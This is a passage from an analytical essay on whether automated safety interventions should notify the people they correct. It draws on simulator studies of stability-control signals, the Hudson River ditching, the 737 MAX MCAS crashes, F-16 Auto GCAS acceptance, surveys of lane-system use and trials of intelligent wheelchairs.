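A car travelling at 20 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² should rotate at 0.25 radians per second, or about 14 degrees per second. If a sensor measures 25 degrees per second, the rear wheels are sliding outwards and the car is about to spin. In a left-hand bend, the system then brakes the right front wheel to slow the rotation. If the car is rotating too slowly because its front wheels are sliding, the system brakes the left rear wheel to turn the car into the bend.

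In a University of Iowa study that NHTSA describes, 120 people faced emergencies in a simulator, such as a vehicle backing into their lane or a bend that tightened unexpectedly. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without stability control and in 6 of 179 runs with it.

Near the limits of grip, a car stops responding normally to its steering wheel. Stability control then brings it back towards the course the driver is steering, unlike a filter that turns the car less than the driver asked. NHTSA argues that this lets people handle an emergency with the steering habits they learned in ordinary driving. Hardly anyone would want to refuse such a correction, so drivers lose little by not being told when it happens.

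Some tall vehicles also have roll stability control, which is a closer match for a safety filter. It acts when the vehicle is still following the driver's course but might tip over, and it makes the vehicle turn less sharply than the driver intended. A driver swerving round an obstacle has more reason to want to know about that correction.

### Lights and a sound during a skid

In 2005 Mazzae and colleagues reported a study for the regulator in which 200 drivers in four age groups drove a simulator on a simulated wet road. According to NHTSA, when stability control acted, each driver got no signal, a steady light, a flashing light or a sound. The light was a picture of a skidding car with the word "ACTIVE" below it. The figures below are for runs with stability control switched on.

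| Signal | Runs that left the road, all drivers | Runs that left the road, older drivers | Runs with a glance at the light's position | Average length of a glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 6% | 28% | 0.3 s |
| Steady light | 8% | 10% | 27% | 0.2 s |
| Flashing light | 8% | 8% | 41% | 0.3 s |
| Sound | 15% | 30% | 27% | 0.6 s |

Drivers who heard the sound left the road in 15% of runs, significantly more than in the other conditions. The difference was clearest among older drivers. Younger drivers also left the road more often with the sound (14% of runs) than with no signal (8%), but that difference was not significant. Novice drivers did slightly better with the sound than without it.

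The flashing light attracted more glances than the steady light or no signal, but it did not measurably affect how many drivers stayed on the road. At 50 mph, a car travels about seven metres during a 0.3-second glance, so a driver could easily miss something important, though the extra glances seem to have done little harm in these emergencies.

Drivers looked towards the instrument panel in 28% of runs with no signal, perhaps to check their speed. The steady light did not raise this figure, and the flashing light raised it by 13 percentage points, so in most runs drivers still did not look. The lights therefore did not distract most drivers in a skid, but they probably did not inform them either. Some drivers may have noticed a light from the corner of the eye, which a count of glances would miss.

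Drivers who received no signal may still have noticed the correction. The Iowa simulator reproduces the sounds and movements of a real car, and drivers can often feel stability control as the brakes act and the engine loses power. The experiment therefore shows what a light or sound adds to a correction that people may already feel, and provides less evidence about corrections too gentle to feel.

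The study could have detected only fairly large benefits. If a good signal reduced road departures from 7% of runs to 4%, which would be an impressive result on real roads, researchers would need about 900 runs with the signal and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the 200 drivers were divided evenly between the four conditions, each would have had to drive through about 18 emergencies. Detecting a change from 7% to 8%, the change seen with the lights, would take around 11,000 runs per condition. The study is good evidence that this particular sound was a bad idea, but weaker evidence that lights make no difference.

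### Why the regulator left the choice to manufacturers

NHTSA made stability control compulsory but neither required nor banned a signal telling drivers that the system is acting. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the agency argued that it could not logically require a flashing light that drew drivers' eyes away from the road in an emergency. It also could not justify banning the light, because drivers who saw it had not crashed more often. It discouraged sounds but did not think one simulator study was enough to prohibit them.

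Consumers Union wanted stability control to alert drivers with both a light and a sound. Its engineers had found that such warnings alerted them to slippery roads before an emergency, which gave them time to slow down. NHTSA agreed that this would be useful on a fairly straight stretch of road, but not while a driver was trying to avoid a collision. It also pointed out that the engineers might have been seeing the light for traction control, which stops the wheels from spinning under power and often shares a light with stability control.

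This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the two sides were partly talking about different benefits.

 

The simulator study measured what happened during the skid, while Consumers Union was concerned with how the driver drove over the next few miles. A signal that doesn't help a driver during a skid could still make them take the next bend more slowly.

Toyota was already using a flashing light and a sound together. It suggested that drivers in the study had looked at the panel for longer after the sound because they were searching for a light to explain it, and that adding a light would prevent this. The glance data give this idea only limited support, because drivers who heard the sound were no more likely to look at the panel than drivers with no signal, and the difference in the length of their glances was not statistically significant. NHTSA answered that Toyota had supplied no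 data, and it still discouraged using the two together.

Two other groups worried about the light itself. Public Citizen thought it might annoy drivers into switching the system off. Advocates, another safety group, wanted manufacturers to use only a steady light, because a flashing one could panic drivers or look like a fault. It also complained that the study had only 20 participants, but it may have confused the study with a separate test of dashboard symbols, which did have 20.

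The worry about faults deserves more attention than it got. NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) requires a telltale (a dashboard light that reports the state of a vehicle system) that stays lit when stability control has a fault. Manufacturers may flash the same telltale to show that the system is working. A driver who glimpses it therefore has to judge whether the system is working or faulty by whether the light is blinking. The simulator study could not reveal this confusion because its light had the word "ACTIVE" underneath.

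An amendment in the Federal Register (2008) clarified that the telltale may also flash for related systems. The standard lists traction control and a function that steadies trailers among them. Sharing a light saves dashboard space but makes the signal less specific.

Cars must also show a continuous light when the driver has switched stability control off, or into a mode too weak to pass the official test. NHTSA considered the need for these two warnings obvious, because a driver who sees one can have the system repaired or switch it back on. But a driver in a skid can do nothing useful with the information that the car is braking a wheel.

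### That, how much and why

NHTSA showed 20 members of the public a series of dashboard icons and asked what each one meant. Few knew what "ESC" stood for. The skidding car did best, because people at least connected it with traction. Nobody understood a triangle with an exclamation mark inside a circular arrow, although several cars were using it. A skidding car with a line through it would have been a misleading sign that stability control was off, since a driver could reasonably take it to mean "no skidding".

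Knowing that stability control acted is nearly as useful to a driver as knowing why. The system acts because the tyres are losing their grip, so a driver who recognises its light can infer that the road is slippery or the speed too high. Knowing how hard the car braked its right front wheel would add little, because the driver cannot brake one wheel on its own.

With the racing filter, by contrast, an arrow that indicates more braking could mean that the corner is tighter than it looks or that the Mazda is too close, and a learner should respond differently to each. The size of the arrow is more useful here, because a learner can brake a little earlier on each lap and watch the arrow shrink. But a learner who doesn't know the reason for the correction may, for example, start braking early at a corner where the only problem was the Mazda.

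*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* proposes that explaining a system's decisions strengthens people's sense of agency, which makes them more willing to accept the system. The idea comes from research showing that people working together find it easier to feel in control of a joint action when they know what their partner intends. A machine could share both its immediate intention, such as "braking now", and its larger goal, such as "staying behind the Mazda".

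The link between agency and acceptance has some support. The article cites an experiment in which people who felt less in control of a system also found it less acceptable. The link between explanation and agency is a hypothesis, and it could fail for safety filters. A driver who reads "steering reduced by half: car alongside" learns the reason for the correction, but also how little of the steering was their own. An honest explanation could therefore destroy an illusion of control, which the article says may keep operators engaged. The article also notes that creating such an illusion raises ethical questions.

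Acceptance is also a doubtful goal. If a filter brakes for a shadow and explains that there was an obstacle ahead, a driver who believes the explanation will accept a mistake. A driver with calibrated trust would see the empty road and trust the filter a little less. Explanations are therefore most valuable when people can check them, which usually means they should name something visible, such as a particular car or wall.

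Messages can also change what people do without changing what they understand. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study in which a car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to take charge and stop the car from hitting an object in front of them. A driver could likewise read every notice from a safety filter and still expect the filter to handle the next emergency.

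How much of this information a driver can use may depend on when it appears. Some manufacturers told the regulator that they would rather show the stability-control signal just after the emergency, and in 2007 NHTSA was analysing an experiment that compared this with a light that flashed during the emergency. A delayed message cannot help with the current manoeuvre, but the lights did not seem to help with that either. It can also give a reason, such as "rear wheels slid: road slippery", when the driver has time to read it and slow down.

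A message might increase the user's sense of agency more if it also offered a choice. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews an experiment in which people felt more in control of an action when they had chosen it from more options. The message "slowed: wall ahead" would help the technician whose robot won't approach its charger, but "slowed: wall ahead, press to dock" would help more.

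## Accident investigations in aviation

In January 2009, flight software on an Airbus without engine power weakened the captain's commands in the last seconds before the plane came down on the Hudson River. His training had not covered this effect, and he had only one chance to land. Everyone survived. In 2018 and 2019, software that Boeing had originally left out of its pilots' manuals pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX airliners, and 346 people died. Flight recorders show in unusual detail what the software did on these flights and how the pilots responded.

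### Firm limits and limits that push back

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Envelope protection keeps the aircraft below the stalling angle and within other limits, such as a maximum bank angle.

The pilot of an Airbus A320 flies by wire, using a small sidestick. *US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the Hudson landing, explains that the aircraft's computers do not carry out a command that would exceed a limit.

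The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how the aircraft's stall protection works. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the position of the stick sets the angle directly. The aircraft returns to the threshold if the pilot lets go, and pulling the stick all the way back can raise the angle only to a safe maximum. With the flaps set as they were in the Hudson River ditching, the threshold was 14.5 degrees and the maximum 17.5, so a stick held halfway back should give about 16. Pilots cannot feel the protection activate and have to look at the airspeed scale, where a black and amber strip marks the speeds at which it works.

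Boeing's 777 follows another design tradition, in which the pilot feels a limit as resistance and can push through it. If the pilot banks past 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank, but the pilot can overpower it to turn more tightly. This could help a pilot dodge another aircraft, but it is less useful to a frightened pilot who is about to stall. The German experiments with automatic swerves showed the same trade-off in cars.

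As with assisted steering, pilots who get more notice of a correction also get more authority over it, so comparing the two designs' accident records couldn't show whether notice alone makes flying safer.

Airbus's protection also depends on working computers and sensors. The A320 has three sets of control rules, called normal, alternate and direct law, and only normal law prevents a stall. In June 2009, an Air France A330 with a similar system lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic and switched to alternate law. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

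### The last hundred feet of flight 1549

US Airways flight 1549 left New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people aboard. Less than two minutes later, at about 2,800 feet, it hit a flock of Canada geese, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. About ten seconds later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The crew never reached the checklist step that called for this. Starting the unit kept the aircraft in normal law, so its stall protection kept working. Sullenberger took the controls from the first officer and soon decided that the Hudson River was the only place he could land.

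Sullenberger later told investigators that he had kept to the best gliding speed until he set the flaps for landing, and had then stayed safely above the lowest speed pilots normally select. The flight recorder showed that he had flown more slowly than he thought. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below that lowest speed. A slower aircraft needs a higher angle of attack to stay up, so he had less room to raise the nose for a gentle touchdown.

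The stall protection was active at 150 feet. At about 100 feet, seven seconds before touchdown, Sullenberger began pulling back on the stick. He pulled harder at 50 feet and held the stick against its rear stop for the last two seconds, but the aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of only 13 to 14 degrees, leaving about 3.5 degrees of margin unused. Airbus simulated the descent and found that additional features of the protection had weakened his commands, including those in the last 50 feet.

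The FAA states that the pilots did not know about this effect. Airbus's training did not describe it, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* called for ground-school lessons on the features that can change how the aircraft responds to the stick. In 2013 the FAA told its inspectors to make sure pilot training covered the effects of envelope protection in emergencies.

It is less clear how much the weakened commands mattered. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, more than three times the rate assumed in its certification. The impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water in. The FAA writes that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose before touchdown. Sullenberger helped prepare and review that account, and he had an obvious interest in the question. The official findings, reproduced in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident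 Board Findings*, attribute the hard touchdown partly to low airspeed, and the low airspeed partly to workload and stress. The NTSB also concluded that the aircraft had given the best performance available for its weight and configuration, which is hard to reconcile with 3.5 unused degrees of angle of attack.

Simulator trials suggest that the landing would have been difficult even without the weakened commands. Pilots who knew what was coming made 12 usable attempts at an unpowered water landing, and only one attempt, by an Airbus test pilot, followed a path as shallow as the certification assumed. On the other 11, the aircraft descended at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees below the horizontal, compared with 3.4 degrees on the real flight. The trials were not designed to isolate the effect of the weakened commands. A better test would repeat the last 100 feet with and without the feature that weakened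 them and compare the descent rates.

The protection as a whole probably helped. Sullenberger was flying low and slowly over water, where height is hard to judge, and he could spare little attention for his instruments. The NTSB points out that the protection let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. Without it, the same pull might have stalled the aircraft just above the river. This is a good argument for a firm limit that works without the pilot's attention, but it doesn't justify leaving the limit's effects out of training. A captain who knew that the nose might respond weakly at low speed would have had another reason to fly faster.

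### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. This could make the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules do not allow. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS partly to preserve the warning that pilots feel through the column, but pilots did not know about the system.

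The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It pushed the nose down only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

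MCAS moved the stabiliser on its own instead of correcting the pilot's commands, so it was not a safety filter. There was no correction for an arrow or a force to indicate. The crashes therefore provide little evidence about whether pilots should see each correction to their commands. They are more relevant to standing notices, because they show what can happen when pilots don't know that a system may intervene.

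Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, an omission that later led to a US disclosure law. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like earlier 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training, and MCAS helped achieve this. That does not prove why Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, but it shows that a manufacturer can benefit when pilots don't notice a difference. A manufacturer's judgement that pilots don't need to know about a difference therefore deserves some suspicion.

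The Lion Air aircraft also could not display the alert "AOA DISAGREE", which earlier 737s could show when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. On the MAX, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which this aircraft did not have. Pilots trained on the earlier model could reasonably have taken the absence of the alert as a sign that the sensors agreed.

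### Three flights with a bad sensor

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook from takeoff through the rest of the flight, falsely warning of a stall. After the crew raised the flaps, the MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut the power again. This test showed that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, but not that MCAS was moving it. The crew had taken three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

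Afterwards, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the shaking column or the use of the switches. The aircraft still had the same fault the next morning, when a different crew took off in it as Lion Air flight 610.

The new crew saw that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and the first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They soon lowered the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, but about two minutes later they raised the flaps and MCAS restarted. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of why they raised them. This looks like an almost pure case of mode confusion, because the crew had switched MCAS off and on again without knowing that it existed.

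Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the switches on his control wheel while the first officer searched for and read out a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning that the aircraft needed constant correction. The first officer used the switches too briefly and ended up pulling on the column with a force of 46 kilograms. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

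On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual to warn pilots that a faulty sensor might cause repeated nose-down movements, and to instruct them to cut the power to the stabiliser and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still angled to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About half a minute before impact, the stabiliser responded briefly to the electric switches, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. The NTSB based this account on a preliminary report, so it is better evidence of what the stabiliser did than of what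 the pilots understood.

### What an alert could have changed

These accidents involved different combinations of missing notice and faulty equipment.

| Flight | Standing notice | Event notice | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Airways 1549 | Pilots learned about stall protection, but not that it could weaken their commands this way | A strip on the airspeed scale marked the protected speeds, but nothing signalled the weakened commands | Worked as designed |
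| Lion Air 610 | None about MCAS | The trim wheel turned and the column grew heavy, but nothing identified the cause | Acted on a false sensor reading |
| Ethiopian 302 | The revised manual described the fault and the remedy | The same physical signs | Acted on a false sensor reading |

On flight 1549, a message about the weakened commands would have come too late to help, because Sullenberger pulled hardest in the last four seconds, when he could do little to gain speed. An earlier warning of low speed might have been more useful. The A320 already had one, a voice that repeats "speed" every few seconds when the aircraft is running out of energy, but it stayed silent because Airbus gives terrain warnings priority. The NTSB counted 15 terrain warnings between 300 feet and the water. A separate ditching checklist included a step to turn them off, but the crew was using the engine-failure checklist,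 which did not, and they had no time to reach its ditching section anyway. Even if the speed warning had sounded, it is meant to prompt pilots to add thrust, and Sullenberger had none to add. Better training therefore seems more promising than another warning sound.

The Lion Air crew had more time, but they also had many alerts to deal with. The faulty sensor made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, along with a light about the pressure in the system that gives the column its feel. Spoken warnings about bank angle and low airspeed followed. A light reading "MCAS ACTIVE" would have added an unfamiliar term, much like the letters "ESC" that puzzled most people in the US test of dashboard icons. A crew that had learned about MCAS could have known from the same light to use the cut-off switches. In this case, the event notice would have been useful mostly to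 a crew that had already received the standing notice.

The physical signs of MCAS were not enough for pilots to identify the problem. The trim wheel in the cockpit turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but MCAS was an extension of an older system that also moved the stabiliser automatically, so a turning wheel was not unusual in itself. The pilots could also feel the column getting heavier. On flight 610, the captain pulled back within two seconds of the first MCAS movement after the flaps came up, but took about ten seconds to use the electric switches. He could tell from the force on the column which way to pull, but not what was causing it or that he should turn the system off.

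Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and follow the right procedure. According to the NTSB, Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the faulty sensor or the other alerts it would trigger, so the test showed how pilots react when they have nothing else to diagnose. On all three flights, the crews' reactions differed from Boeing's assumptions. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, on this difference and notes that he stressed the agency had not analysed the accident pilots' actions.

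The NTSB recommended cockpit systems that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts go off at once. It compared the MAX crashes with the Air France accident, in which a succession of messages did not help the crew work out that their airspeed probes were blocked. One of those messages reported the switch to alternate law, but even an accurate alert can fail when the crew has too many others to deal with.

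The Ethiopian crash is the strongest evidence that disclosure alone would not have been enough. By then the manual described the fault, and the crew apparently found the right switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. An alert might have led them to the switches earlier, but it could not have corrected the sensor reading or stopped MCAS from acting on it repeatedly. Boeing's redesign addressed those problems directly. According to Boeing, MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes so hard that the pilot cannot override it with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training. It seems right to me to set the same priority for safety filters, and to fix a design that lets one bad sensor crash the vehicle before improving its warning light.

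### Corrections that leave no report

Accident reports can show that a failure is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. If a silent protection prevented 999 stalls and confused one crew into crashing, investigators would write one report, about the crash. The pilots in the other 999 cases might never learn that they had been in danger. The same bias can hide the drawbacks of announced corrections, because nobody investigates a warning that distracts a pilot for three seconds with no consequences.

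Under Indonesian rules, the Lion Air flight to Jakarta counted as a serious incident that called for an investigation. But the captain's report left out the most alarming details, the manager on duty treated the problem as a routine fault, and the safety department did not process the report before the aircraft took off again. Investigators studied the flight closely only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

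Flight recorders capture what pilots did better than what they believed. Sullenberger survived the Hudson River ditching, so investigators could compare the speed he thought he had been flying with the recorded data. The MAX crews died, so investigators could not ask them why they raised the flaps or turned the power back on. Investigators also cannot rerun a flight with a better manual. The NTSB had good reasons to recommend training on weakened commands after the Hudson ditching, but investigators could not test whether such training would have softened the landing.

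Flight data can be used to count successful corrections. The F-16's ground-avoidance system records every activation, including those that save the aircraft. Flight 1549's recorder stored the position of the captain's stick along with data on the aircraft's motion. Airlines could search similar recordings from ordinary flights for moments when an aircraft did less than its pilot commanded, and ask the pilots whether they had noticed.

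## Field studies and surveys of trust and use

The US Air Force added six systems to the F-16 that only warned pilots about the ground before it added one that could pull the aircraft up by itself. The warnings often came too early, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. Many drivers have done the same with lane-departure beeps. Field studies provide fairly good evidence about which systems people keep switched on, but less about whether people trust them to the right degree.

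### When the F-16 takes over

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or unconscious. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's research programme on automatic collision avoidance, told the magazine that six warning systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Pilots may have stopped paying attention to the warnings because they were annoying, but even a perfect warning can't save an unconscious pilot, so the unchanged rate doesn't show how many died for that reason.

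The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-avoidance system, in September 2014. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on the map, works out the profile of the highest ground ahead, and keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up. It takes over when that path is about to meet the ground.

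As the aircraft nears this point, two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other, and the pilot hears a warning. The system then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is out of danger. A conscious pilot can pull harder. The first pilot the system saved, in November 2014, pulled seven times the force of gravity and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. Pilots can also switch the system off.

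Auto GCAS waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain, well past the 1.5-second limit from the test dives. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that its designers also ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision.

### How pilots came to accept it

Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017. To find out what changed their minds, Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each. The most important factor was that the system avoided false alarms. Once the pilots stopped worrying that it would interfere with their flying, they were much more willing to accept it. They had also seen it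 work reliably in tests, and its recovery manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training.

The test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate a takeover. The chevrons also show how much room is left, and Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot in combat might use them to fly lower than before. They also worry that a pilot who trusted the system too much might treat it as a weapon. The interviews did not show that any pilot had done either. The same concern applies to any display that shows how close a filter is to acting, since a bold driver could use it to find the limit, although a cautious driver could use it to keep a safe distance.

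Test pilots are unusual users, and the study reports themes from their interviews but not how many pilots raised each one. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots and found that their use of the system was strongly related to how useful they thought it was. However, a single survey can't show whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to find it useful by flying with it. Longer studies are better suited to that question. One example is *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), which began with a year of interviews with F-16 pilots.

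Saves have probably helped build pilots' trust too. ASASI lists four confirmed saves, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits the system with 12, involving 13 pilots. The second pilot it saved wrote to the laboratory that it had "worked as advertised". Pilots hear about saves because they are dramatic and leave a witness. A filter that trims a driver's steering by two degrees produces no such stories, even if it prevents many scrapes. But a list of saves is one-sided, because it leaves out any unnecessary takeovers.

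### Which lane systems drivers leave on

Lane-departure warning alerts drivers who drift out of their lane without signalling. Lane-departure prevention also moves the car back, by steering or by braking the wheels on one side. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports the settings of 2,384 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for servicing. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. They recorded only systems that keep the driver's last setting when the car restarts.

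The table covers the 2,362 cars in the latest study that had both warning and prevention. The warning was on, with or without prevention, in 87% of the cars. An IIHS study in 2016 found 51%, and IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an earlier sample of Hondas in which a third had the system on.

| Maker | Main warning besides a visual one | Both off | Warning only | Prevention on |
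|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Vibrating wheel | 22% | 42% | 35% |
| Honda | Vibrating wheel, then a sound | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Hyundai | Sound | 34% | 7% | 58% |
| Kia | Sound | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Volvo | Vibrating wheel | 7% | 4% | 89% |

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts. This is a little optimistic, because Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the cars in the study and nearly all of them had the system on. If each maker counted equally, the share of cars with it on would be about 77% instead of 87%. Still, use of prevention had risen since 2016 in Fords, Hondas and Volvos, so the different mix of cars doesn't explain the whole increase.

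The better evidence that drivers prefer vibration to sound comes from a large, older field study cited by Cox and colleagues, in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Cox and colleagues think the preference is clear because the two makers that rely on sound had the most systems switched off, but their statistical model gives this less support. The model allows for differences such as the age of the car and how drivers turn the system off. In it, Hondas, which vibrate, were 10% more likely than Kias to have the system on, and Hyundais, which beep, were 13% more likely, but neither difference was statistically significant.

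Drivers also seem to prefer cars that correct lane drift to cars that only warn of it. Cars with prevention were 54% more likely to have their lane system on than cars with only a warning. However, only 22 cars had just a warning. All 12 Mazdas had it on, compared with one of the ten Hyundais, so the result depends on the ten Hyundais. The 2016 study, in which warning-only systems were much more common, found a difference of 35%.

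A follow-up to that study found that drivers were more likely to leave prevention on if it steered earlier and stopped more drifts. F-16 pilots, by contrast, wanted a system that waited until the last moment. This is probably because pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and an early correction would ruin an attack run, whereas drivers seldom mean to drift out of their lane.

High use doesn't necessarily mean approval. Lane systems that drivers could turn off only through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Some drivers may have wanted the system off but not enough to search for the setting, and others may not have known they had the system. The likelihood that the system was on was 2% lower for each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer. Drivers may tire of the system over time, but the researchers observed each car only once, so they could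 not see whether any driver's use changed.

Ford, Mazda and some Volvo models let drivers keep the steering help and turn off the warning. Counting the drivers who do this would show how many want correction without an alert, although they could still feel the wheel move. However, the published figures combine these drivers with those who kept both.

### What owners believe their cars can do

A driver can leave a safety system on for years and still misunderstand it. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024) cites a survey in which between 27% and 79% of consumers, depending on the technology, had misperceptions about the limits of crash-avoidance technologies in their own cars.

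These mistakes matter most when a driver expects protection that the car does not provide. An owner who thinks automatic braking detects every cyclist may look less carefully for them. But the survey measured beliefs, and a driver with a false belief may still drive carefully. It also doesn't show whether silence caused the misunderstandings. Many crash-avoidance systems beep, flash or brake hard enough to notice, yet their owners were often wrong about them. These signals don't reveal which hazards a system misses, because they occur only when it detects something.

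The evidence of harmful over-reliance is stronger for partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises. According to GAO, accident investigators found that drivers' misuse of partial automation played a role in three fatal crashes. IIHS argues that these systems bore drivers and give them a false sense of security, whereas features such as automatic braking act only when there is danger.

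A safety filter could resemble either kind of system. One that acts twice a year gives a driver little chance to depend on it, but a smooth filter that acts on every other bend might lead to habits more like those of people who use partial automation. The racing drivers who slowed slightly when they lost their filter had used it for only ten minutes, so their results don't show how drivers would respond after a year of use.

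### Wheelchair users on being corrected

Care homes often refuse powered wheelchairs to residents with dementia because they might hurt themselves or others. A chair that prevents collisions could give them back some independence, but they may forget how it works or find it frightening. In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) asked ten care-home residents with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, aged 62 to 98, to try such a chair. Five had already been refused a powered wheelchair.

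A researcher with a wireless joystick did the work of the chair's software from the background. The team had explained this beforehand, but several participants talked as if the chair were acting by itself. A standing notice is little help to a person who can't remember it, which is a good reason to give this group event notices as well.

Participants tried three modes over five sessions of about 90 minutes each:

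- In basic safety mode, the chair slowed down within 0.6 metres of an obstacle and stopped at 0.3 metres. A voice said "Slowing down" or "Stopping", and the joystick vibrated.
- In steering correction mode, the chair steered away from obstacles without slowing down. The voice said "Turning away", and the joystick vibrated.
- In automatic mode, the chair did all the driving after a single announcement at the start. The user could still stop it.

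Participants ranked the modes after each of five tasks. They preferred steering correction to basic safety in 28 of 50 comparisons and the reverse in nine, with no preference in the rest. They also preferred steering correction to automatic driving, by 26 to 17. Users in trials of earlier chairs, including the one in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013), had complained that being stopped was frustrating. Steering correction changed more of users' joystick commands, but it let them keep moving.

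Both correcting modes used a voice and a vibration, so the rankings don't compare silent correction with announced correction. In interviews, however, participants described how they reacted to the signals. One understood the vibration as "just watch out, something coming", and another called it a "caution indicator". A third said of the spoken prompts, "I was just tired of hearing that voice", and wanted the chair to do its job. She still wanted to know when the chair corrected her, and she liked the jerk when it started or stopped abruptly because it let her know she was doing something wrong.

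Other participants wanted more information. Three asked for better feedback on where the obstacles were or which way to steer. One often fell asleep in automatic mode, wished the chair would talk to her, and worried she would forget how to drive. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend feedback that suits the individual and can change over time. A person with memory problems might need constant reminders, while someone who is easily agitated might do better with none. The same person's needs can also change from day to day.

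Some participants tested the chair themselves. One deliberately tried to run into things because, she said, "I want confidence in the chair." This is a sensible way to learn how far to trust the chair, at least at 0.3 metres per second, and it works even if the chair never announces a correction. But a chair that stops for a box may still miss a glass door or a step.

People without cognitive impairment have similar mixed feelings. Kairy, Rushton and colleagues showed a four-minute video of an intelligent wheelchair to 12 experienced powered wheelchair users and four caregivers (*Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives*, 2014). A 25-year-old woman trusted her own reflexes more than the machine's. A 22-year-old man thought the chair might react faster than he could in an emergency. A man of the same age and diagnosis, probably the same person, feared he would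 rely on it too much and become lazy. None of the participants had driven the chair, so they were describing what they expected.

### Hidden help, hidden mistakes and too many notices

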